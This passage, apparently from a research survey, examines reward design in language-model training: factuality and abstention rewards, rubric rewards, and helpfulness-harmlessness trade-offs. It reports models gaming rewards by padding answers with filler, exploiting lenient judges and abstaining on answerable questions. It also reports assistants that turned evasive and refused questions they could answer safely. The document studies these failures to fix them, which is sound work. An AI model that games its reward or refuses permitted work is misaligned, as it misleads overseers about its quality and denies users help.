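Amatya and colleagues repeated the Meta training with about a tenth of the steps and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general factual instructions, but the number of supported claims fell on both. They note that they cannot tell from such a short run whether the full training works.

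Their analysis of the reward does not depend on the length of the run. They counted filler, meaning true claims that do not address the question, and found that answers with more of it tended to receive higher rewards. About 36% of the model's biographies contained filler. It was about as common in models trained with other methods, so the figure does not show that this reward caused it. Adding the relevance term made no measurable difference in this short run. The model's answers won the comparison only about a third of the time, so the term contributed 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

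Amatya and colleagues also had two people check 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. VeriScore treats a true claim the same as a false one if its search finds no support. This probably adds to the incentive to make general statements, since evidence for them is easier to find than for an obscure detail of someone's life.

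### Making one error cost everything

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, saw the same hack when they trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward. The model's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to everyday requests, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The model had learned to add irrelevant facts and to replace informative details with trivially true statements.

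One tested reward is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Filler cannot raise this reward, because true claims do not make up for a false one. With this reward, the AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

However, an all-or-nothing reward brings back the original incentive to write very little. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with one claim earns 0.95 on average, an answer with ten earns 0.60 and an answer with fifty earns 0.08. The penalty for drifting from the reference model kept the answers informative, though it doesn't measure detail directly. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set that penalty to a third of the strength that worked, the model got the reward by writing very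 short, uninformative answers.

### Rewards for abstaining

On questions with a single correct answer, a model can avoid being wrong by replying "I don't know". An ordinary reward for correctness scores this reply the same as a wrong answer, so the model earns a higher average score by guessing. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Without access to documents, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 31.0% correct and 20.5% wrong on four sets of questions after this training, compared with 36.7% correct and 63.3% wrong after training with a reward that treated abstaining as an error.

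If the model has a probability *p* of being right, attempting an answer under this scheme earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so abstaining scores higher whenever *p* is below one half. *TIAR* (2026) criticises this fixed threshold and varies the reward for abstaining, from 1 on questions where every attempt fails to −1 where every attempt succeeds. That reward is still 0 at *p* = 0.5, so the break-even point stays the same, but the model's gain from choosing correctly between answering and abstaining changes.

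The reward for abstaining can be hard to balance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2-billion-parameter Granite model never abstained when this reward was −0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3. At 0.3, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. *KARL* (2026) notes that a model may also not recover from constant abstention, because it learns nothing when every response in a group gets the same reward.

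A model can learn to abstain even on questions it can answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions, penalising errors heavily enough that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten steps, the median probability of attempting an easy question fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. Training on the hard questions had made the model abstain on easy ones too, because both depend on the same parameters.

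The penalty for drifting from the reference model did not prevent this, because its effect on the decision to answer weakens as the model comes to make the same choice more consistently. Che and colleagues also show that GRPO's normalisation cancels the designer's choice of penalty when only one response in a group attempts an answer.

Evaluation can hide the same failure. Amatya and colleagues tested a published model trained with KnowRL, a method that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Under that scheme, abstaining has a higher expected score than answering whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds. On a set of 500 difficult questions, accuracy among the questions the model answered rose from 2.00% before training to 5.71% after. But refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

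Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training, so the model must always answer and state its confidence. It earns reward for being correct and for confidence that matches its accuracy, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only after training. In their test, the share of questions on which the model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

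When a model must either answer or abstain, abstaining from a long answer discards the parts it would have got right. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) scored models on the harmonic mean of precision and a capped count of supported claims. Training to abstain cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 61.5 to 24.2, while a VeriScore reward and the all-or-nothing reward each raised it to about 68. Their own method reached 71.8 by training the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to keep only the reliable material in its answer. The harmonic-mean score, like the Meta reward without its third term, gives full credit for irrelevant facts. But Luo and colleagues made their training examples by removing or softening doubtful content in existing answers, so the examples were unlikely to teach the model to add filler.

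## Covering every rubric item against a concise and correct answer

A rubric lists in advance what an answer to a particular question should contain, and a judge checks the answer against the list. The factuality rewards instead counted whatever claims an answer made. Developers use rubrics when a question has no single right answer, as with requests for medical advice. Training on a rubric is the closest published parallel to rewarding a model for answering every part of a question.

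Each item *k* has a weight w_k, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it (s_k = 1) or not (s_k = 0). The reward is the weighted share of items met:

R = (sum of w_k × s_k) / (sum of w_k).

Some rubrics also include negatively weighted items for faults, and an answer earns credit on these by avoiding the fault. In RubricHub, the collection used in most of the experiments below, language models wrote the items and all the weights are positive. A medical prompt has about 26 items. For example, one item requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy. During training, the judge sees the rubric but the model does not.

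### The same judges with and without the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The reward came from either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more reliable. For evaluation, they used a panel of three stronger models not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical answers, GPT-OSS-120B's judgments matched the panel's on about 92% of the items, and GPT-4o-mini's on about 83%.

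In the medical run with the better training judge, the panel's verdict depended on whether it had the rubric. Scoring against the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
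| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, while the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Science answers declined less, but with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

The correctness rating counts errors and ignores length, so an answer with three or four false claims gets a 3 whether it makes ten claims or fifty. For a given prompt, answers that met more rubric items also made more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and more false ones (0.18), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.03). Correctness probably fell because the model said more, not because it became less careful, though a patient reading the answer still encounters more mistakes.

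The overall preference also depends on the judges' instructions, which tell them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. Ryu and colleagues, who later repeated the medical training with the same starting model and rubrics, tried both these instructions and a set from another study. One of their models beat the untrained model in 14.3% of comparisons under the first set and 65.2% under the second. They did not publish a result under the second set for a model trained on plain rubric coverage. The growth in length can be measured without a judge, but how much worse the longer answers are depends partly on how heavily the judge penalizes length.

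The decline was smaller on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Overall quality fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but that balance can't explain the ratings, since the judges who gave them saw no rubric and the model never trained on HealthBench. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less, from 2,067 characters to 3,444.

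### Items that reward presence

To find out why longer answers scored well, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items from 500 medical prompts by what each one checks. Presence items reward an answer for containing something, while absence items reward it for being free of errors or other faults.

| Kind of item | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
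| Facts, lists and topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence items** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence items** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The trained model's gain on presence items raised its reward by about 13.4 points out of 100, and its loss on absence items lowered it by about 0.2. Even if the model had failed every absence item, it would have lost only 4.4 points, leaving a net gain of 9.

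The wording of the absence items weakens them further. An item that forbids incorrect statements penalizes only the first one, like the ban on the letter "v" in Prime Intellect's experiment. The untrained model already failed nearly two thirds of the correctness items, so on most of them further errors could not lower its score.

The hidden rubric probably adds to the incentive to write more. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, the panel scored its medical answers 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. Training with GPT-4o-mini never brought the score above 0.38. The model could cover most items if told what they were, but it had to guess which ones a rubric would contain. Every extra sentence is another guess, and a wrong guess barely lowers the score. This incentive should be weaker when a question states its own parts, as in the conciseness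 example.

These runs contain almost no reward for brevity, so they do not test two competing terms. They correspond to a coverage weight close to 1 in the four-part question. Mahmoud and colleagues also note that their evidence is correlational, because they did not train on rubrics with a different balance, and that they ran each setting only once.

Training on rubrics can shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer fell from 683 tokens to 425 after training with human-written rubrics, and to 364 with the reusable criteria that the paper proposes.

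### Full credit for half an item

Some rubric items have several requirements, such as naming a treatment and explaining why it is necessary. The training judges had instructions to reject an answer that missed any requirement, but they often gave credit anyway. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases across four runs in which the training judge newly accepted an item that all three panel models rejected. In 36.0% of these cases, the answer met only part of an item with several requirements. In most of the others, the judge credited a point the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic.

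Such errors became more common as training with the weaker judge went on. On medical prompts, the panel rejected 39% of newly credited items at the first check and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the weaker judge also did worse on HealthBench. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the other model reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

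If a judge gives full credit for half an item, adding a conciseness term would favor half-answers. Suppose each part of the four-part question has two halves of 15 words, and the judge credits a part when it finds either half. Answering half of every part takes 60 words, for a coverage of 1 and a conciseness of 0.5. With a coverage weight of 0.6, this reply earns 0.80 and the full answer earns 0.60. The half-answer scores higher than the full one at every weight below 1, and higher than the empty reply at every weight above one third. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, however, saving words cannot have been the reason for half-answers, because the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini wrote answers four times as long as before.

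*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The model's score from a stronger judge peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. By then every answer ran to the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

Their remedy removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single item earns reward every time. Removing half the items reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, random removal leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and only adds noise, mostly to answers that depend on a single item. Presence items therefore keep their average advantage over absence items, and the model still has an incentive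 to pad its answers.

### How much of a score is length?

Developers also report rubric scores as evidence of model quality, so the effect of length matters outside training. OpenAI noted in its GPT-5.5 system card, published in April 2026, that long answers have more chances to meet rubric items that add points. It now adjusts its HealthBench scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and a longer one loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond that. Of the five models OpenAI listed, GPT-5.1 had the highest unadjusted score, 64.2, and the lowest adjusted score, 50.9. Its answers averaged 4,222 characters.

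Other developers' results change just as much. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives adjusted scores on the benchmark's hard subset of 25.3 for the medical model KMed-31B, whose answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and 41.2 for GPT-5.6-sol, whose answers averaged about 1,700. Without the adjustment, the scores would be roughly 42 and 39, putting KMed-31B ahead.

Whether a model has improved at all can depend on the size of the length adjustment. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that medical fine-tuning raised a 70-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points while its answers grew by 1,810 characters. The gain fell to 4.6 points after an adjustment of 1.47 points per 500 characters, the rate OpenAI uses for a different version of the benchmark, HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's rate for the full HealthBench would subtract 10.8 points for the extra length, more than the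 entire gain.

Even with a length penalty, the shortest answer may not score best. *MDIA* (2026) reports how a group of cooperating medical agents scored on HealthBench Professional by answer length. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 because they left out required items. Those between 2,000 and 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. Above 5,000, the penalty outweighed what the extra text added to the score. If early sentences cover more items than later ones, the Pareto front between coverage and brevity bulges outwards, unlike the straight front in the four-part question, so a weighted sum can select a medium length. The figures compare answers to different questions, though, so they only suggest how length affects the score on any one question.

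### A theorem about omitted qualities

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about rewards that leave out something the designer values. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A system optimises a reward that rises with some of these attributes and does not depend on the others. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

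Their first theorem states that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little, spend the freed resource on a rewarded attribute and earn more reward, so it would not have settled.

This doesn't yet mean that the person ends up worse off. The second theorem gives the condition under which utility eventually falls below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For every level of utility, the possible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, so pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. This can happen when each attribute has diminishing returns.

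Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the designer's utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. A balanced system could have 5 of each, for a utility of 20. If the reward counts only revenue and engagement, the system earns the most reward with about 7.1 of each. If no attribute can go below zero, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and utility drops to about 14.1.

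To apply the theorem to rubrics, we can treat completeness as rewarded, conciseness as omitted, and the token limit on answers as the shared resource. Conciseness is then the unused part of the limit, and the theorem predicts that the model will use the whole limit. When Ryu and colleagues trained on plain coverage, the answers averaged 9,195 characters, about what their 2,000-token limit allows. GPT-5.4 rated the answers' conciseness at 1.14 on a scale that starts at 1.

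The other qualities fit less well. Correctness and relevance need not use up tokens, since a true sentence can be as short as a false one, so higher coverage does not force them down. In the same run they fell to 3.77 and 4.05, well above the minimum. The rubric also didn't omit them completely, and the theorem does not cover attributes with a small weight. It also assumes that more of a rewarded attribute always increases the reward, whereas a rubric item adds no further reward once the answer meets it. A model that had met every item could not raise its reward by writing more, though none of these models came close to that point.

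A larger problem is that the theorem describes a system that gains something from every resource it uses, so it explains why a model has no reason to be brief but not why it writes text that adds nothing to its reward. Ryu and colleagues print an answer about coughs and allergies from the model trained on coverage. The model signs off as "Qwen" and starts again more than once, and it recommends the same three antihistamines four times. Each new pass adds a few details, such as air filters, but most of the text repeats points the model has already received credit for.

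Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can keep gaining by regularly updating the reward so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. Their proof assumes that the system changes slowly between updates and wastes no resources. OnlineRubrics, a method that Ryu and colleagues tested, similarly adds rubric items at every step after comparing the model's answers with those of a reference model. The model's answers still averaged 8,736 characters. The repetition in the coughing answer is the sort of waste that the proof assumes does not occur.

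### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu and colleagues' own method, FORK, measures precision as well as coverage. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. FORK splits an answer into sentences and drops greetings and headings. A language model then identifies which sentences help to meet each rubric item. Each item has one unit of credit, shared equally among those sentences, so repeating a point divides its credit. The model sets a threshold for the answer, and a sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches the threshold. The model also checks each sentence for factual errors.

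With precision *P* and coverage *C*, the reward is

F = (1 + β²) × P × C / (β² × P + C).

At β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of the two, and a larger β gives coverage more influence. The table applies it to the four-part question, with one correct sentence per part.

| Reply | Coverage | Precision | Reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Four parts | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Four parts and four sentences of filler | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
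| Four parts and twelve sentences of filler | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The full answer without filler is best at every β. Unlike a score based on word count, precision falls only when a sentence is wrong or unnecessary, so one answer can earn full marks for both terms, and the designer no longer has to decide how many words a part is worth.

The results below are for medical prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the trained model beat the untrained model, under the instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues wrote.

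| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, with heavier absence items | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
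| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK reduced coverage by 3.2 points compared with training on coverage alone, though coverage stayed well above the untrained model's. With β at 1.25, coverage was 35.8%, the same as without the precision term, and precision was still 49.0%. These answers were less than half as long as those of the model trained on coverage alone, so more than half of that model's text had added nothing to its coverage score.

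Coverage fell more in science. With β at 1.25, it dropped from 31.4% to 30.4% on RubricHub's science prompts and from 64.4% to 58.9% on ResearchQA, a separate set of research questions. The win rate on ResearchQA rose from 16.1% to 67.1%. A developer who valued coverage above everything else could reasonably reject that tradeoff.

Ryu and colleagues report necessity only as part of precision, but GPT-5.4 also rated the medical answers on separate qualities.

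| Quality | Untrained | Coverage | FORK, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.73 |
| Factual correctness | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Conciseness | 5.58 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| Relevance | 5.95 | 4.05 | 5.87 |
| Safety | 5.46 | 4.98 | 6.06 |
| Overall | 4.94 | 3.29 | 5.20 |

FORK's answers were rated more complete than those of the model trained only for completeness, even though they met fewer rubric items. Rubric coverage is therefore an imperfect measure of completeness too. Correctness only returned to about the untrained level, so the precision term mostly prevented a loss of correctness. One printed example shows how padding can introduce errors. A model trained on coverage correctly calculates that a force does 2π units of work around a circle. It then adds a verification step that wrongly calls the force conservative, which would make the work zero, and repeats its original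 answer.

The win rates are less certain than the lengths. With the second set of instructions, FORK at β = 1 won 84.8% of comparisons, but a variant whose answers were nearly twice as long won 88.6%. Necessity is also hard to judge. On 40 answers, the training judge's direct judgements of necessity correlated at only 0.53 with those of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for correctness. The credit system was more reliable than asking the judge directly. It marked 51% of the sentences in the 40 answers as unnecessary, and deleting 40% of all sentences, starting with the marked ones, barely reduced coverage.

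### Simpler remedies

Two of the rewards in the table are attempts to fix the rubric without changing how it works. One adds two general items to every rubric, requiring everything in the answer to be necessary and correct, respectively. The other has a language model raise the weights of the absence items. Neither made the answers much shorter, which suggests that the imbalance in weights is not the whole problem. A yes-or-no item about the entire answer gives the model no credit for removing one of thirty useless sentences, whereas precision rises with each one removed.

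Using the judge's overall preference as the reward produced nearly as high a win rate as FORK. This reward favors answers that beat the untrained model's in a comparison that considers coverage, necessity and correctness together. However, coverage was five points lower than with FORK, and the reward closely resembles the test used to measure win rate.

A direct penalty on length can also keep a rubric reward from making responses too long. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three ways of training a model to reason about sound. With a rubric and no length penalty, responses grew until their length became unstable. Ordinary GRPO, without the rubric reward for reasoning, shrank them almost to nothing. With both the rubric and the penalty, length stayed steady throughout training.

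FORK counts sentences and ignores their length, so a model can keep its precision high by packing extra material into a sentence that is already necessary. The answer about coughs from a FORK-trained model includes a sentence of about 70 words that recommends seeing a doctor and also covers allergy tests, three kinds of medicine, humidifiers and cigarette smoke. FORK would not penalize vague answers either, because a vague sentence that the judge accepts as covering part of the question counts as necessary and is unlikely to contain a factual error.

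## Helpfulness against harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness are usually compatible, whereas coverage and brevity conflict on almost every question. The best reply to a request for a bread recipe, for example, is both helpful and harmless. The two goals conflict only when someone asks for something that is dangerous or could be if misused. A reward for both therefore has to work on many prompts where they are compatible and a few where they conflict.

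### How an assistant became evasive

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In some conversations, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. In others, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train preference models, which predict which reply people would favour, and then used the predictions as the reward.

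A preference model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance when judging the other. Models trained on both kinds of data did better, favouring helpful replies to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones. Larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds. Because the reward was a single score, those proportions served as the weighting between the two goals.

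*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up to this work, reports that the assistant still became evasive. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant learned to evade questions it could have answered safely too. Similarly, Che and colleagues found that training on hard questions made a model abstain on easy ones.

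The data collection may have contributed to this evasiveness. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful reply at each turn, which produced many examples of what to avoid, but Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. *Constitutional AI* aimed for an assistant that engages with every request and explains its refusals instead of being evasive.

Helpfulness and harmlessness are not simple opposites, even in preference data. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The harmlessness-only models did best overall, except on tasks where a proper answer was better than a refusal. They also beat the helpfulness-only models at identifying replies that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise.

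### Three rules for one request

Some requests have both legitimate and harmful uses. If judges score three possible replies to such a request from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and safety, a designer could add the scores, multiply them, or look for the most helpful reply with a safety score of at least 0.5.

| Reply | Help | Safety | Sum | Product | Help, if safety is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
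| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full compliance | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Not allowed |
| Careful partial answer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The partial answer comes last under the sum and first under the other two rules. With weight *w* on help, the refusal earns 1 − *w*, full compliance earns *w*, and the partial answer earns 0.5 − 0.1*w*. One of the first two always earns at least 0.5, so the partial answer never wins, whatever the weights. It lies in a non-convex part of the Pareto front, like the 72-word reply in the four-part question. If its help score were 0.6 instead of 0.4, it would come first under the sum too.

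A full answer to the bread recipe prompt scores 1 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so it wins under every rule. The choice of rule matters only on the minority of prompts where the two goals conflict.

### A weight that changes during training

The Lagrangian method turns a limit on one term into a weight that training adjusts. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the replies to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

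From these judgements, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model *R* for helpfulness and a cost model *C* for harm. The safe and unsafe labels anchor the zero point of *C*, so harmful replies should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. The aim is to make the average of *R* as high as possible while keeping the average of *C* at or below a threshold. Let *J* be the average cost minus the threshold, which is positive when the model exceeds the limit. Training alternates between two steps:

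1. Update the language model to increase (R − λC)/(1 + λ), where λ is the current weight on harm. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ rises.
2. Update the weight with ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × J, where α sets the speed and a moving average of recent costs supplies *J*.

In the second of three training rounds, the threshold was −3, λ started at 0.5 and α was 0.04. An average reply cost of −1 would make *J* 2 and raise λ to 0.52, while an average of −5 would make *J* −2 and lower λ to 0.48. The pressure on the model to be safe therefore increases only while the average cost is above the threshold.

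Over the three rounds, the share of evaluated replies that were harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the constraint, because Dai and colleagues also collected new judgements in each round and added prompts from successful attacks on the model.

A more direct test compared the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Fixed weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided these extremes but still gave smaller improvements than the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4.

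The designer now has to choose a threshold instead of a weight. This is easier in one respect, since a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe replies. But other values have no such meaning, and the method gives no reason to prefer a threshold of −3 to one of −2.

### What an average limit allows

Dai and colleagues first apply the constraint to every reply, then only to the average, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible reply is safe. Under the average limit, a model choosing among the three replies in the table can refuse half the time and fully comply half the time, because its average safety of 0.5 meets the limit. Its average help is also 0.5, which beats the 0.4 of a model that always gives the partial answer.

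The Lagrangian method can't favour the partial answer either, because at any given moment it is still a weighted sum, which can't favour an answer that lies in a dent in the trade-off curve. Leaving aside the division by 1 + λ, its score is help + λ × (safety − 0.5). The partial answer scores 0.4 whatever λ is. The refusal scores 0.5λ and full compliance scores 1 − 0.5λ. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

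In this example, refusal and compliance score the same at λ = 1, so training with λ fixed at 1 would not favour any particular mixture of the two. An adjustable λ rises when the model complies too often and falls when it refuses too often, which pushes the model back towards the limit.

A limit on average cost can also be met while some replies are harmful. If nine replies in ten have a cost of −4 and the tenth is harmful, with a cost of +4, the average is −3.2, which satisfies the strictest threshold that Dai and colleagues used. Adding more harmless prompts to the training data would make the limit easier to meet without making any dangerous reply safer.

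Later methods change the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that *Safe RLHF* offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and uses a statistical framework that guarantees this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that constrains the distribution of costs instead of only their average. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes.

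### When more of a reward starts to hurt

Constraints can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for the point beyond which raising an imperfect reward makes the output worse. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They averaged several other metrics of the text's quality and diversity to get a held-out measure.

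Training on either reward alone made the held-out score rise and then fall. A surface fitted to the results of all these runs showed the held-out score for each combination of the two rewards. Its highest point was at different values from the two peaks found separately, so the useful limit for one reward depended on the level of the other.

No single run had reached the estimated peak on the surface, so Moskovitz and colleagues tested it by using its coordinates as training targets. Their best method kept the model close to its starting point while requiring both rewards to hit their targets. If a reward overshot its target, its weight could become negative and push the reward back down. The joint targets gave better held-out scores than the separate ones, and targets 10% higher or lower did worse. The method also scored higher than training with fixed weights and was more stable when training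 ran three times as long.

Neither of these rewards measured safety, and GPT-2 is far weaker than a current assistant. But the result is a reason not to choose a safety threshold by training on safety alone and then reuse it after adding helpfulness. It also gives designers a way to choose thresholds from evidence, if they have a held-out measure they trust. Finding the targets took ten training runs, while a search that adjusted them during training needed only one run of twice the usual length. However, Moskovitz and colleagues note that the range of workable targets was small enough for the search to have started near a good one.

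### Multiplying help by safety

OpenAI multiplied the helpfulness and safety rewards when it trained GPT-5. Its earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of the earlier approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. The earlier model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

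Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the user's intent. For each safety-related prompt, the reward is

r = h × s,

where the helpfulness score *h* and the safety score *s* both run from 0 to 1. A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy has *s* = 0, a minor or borderline one has a value in between, and a compliant reply has *s* = 1. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives.

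In a product, each score weights the other. A gain in help raises the reward by that gain times *s*, so it adds nothing when the reply is severely unsafe. Making a useless reply safer also adds nothing. If safety were a yes-or-no score, the product would be a conditioned reward that counts help only when the reply is safe. Unlike an average limit, a product also gives no reward to a mixture of refusal and full compliance. Both get 0 in the table, so any mixture of them averages 0, compared with 0.2 for the partial answer.

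However, the ranking changes if the judge gives credit for indirect help. A refusal that includes a reason and some alternatives might score 0.3 for help instead of 0. Its product is then 0.3, which is higher than the partial answer's. The designer doesn't set an explicit weight, but the guidelines for scoring indirect help determine how often the model should refuse.

The safety scale matters too. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximizing helpfulness while strictly following the policy, but multiplying the scores enforces this strictness only for violations that score 0. A fully helpful reply with a borderline safety score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, more than a perfectly safe reply with a help score of 0.4. Someone therefore has to decide how quickly *s* should fall as violations become more serious. Multiplication also requires scores with a meaningful zero and no negative values,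 because a reply with negative scores on both terms could get a positive reward.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models that were otherwise alike. They sampled four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Safe-completion training made replies safer when a request had both harmless and harmful uses, and left safety about the same when the request was clearly benign or clearly malicious. In both this comparison and one between o3 and GPT-5, the remaining violations were less severe and the replies were substantially more helpful.

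Yuan and colleagues averaged helpfulness only over safe replies. If one model gives unsafe replies to the hardest prompts, those prompts drop out of its average, so the two averages may cover different mixtures of prompts. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication, because safe-completion training included new example answers that demonstrated partial help and explained refusals, and OpenAI had rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that it previously refused.

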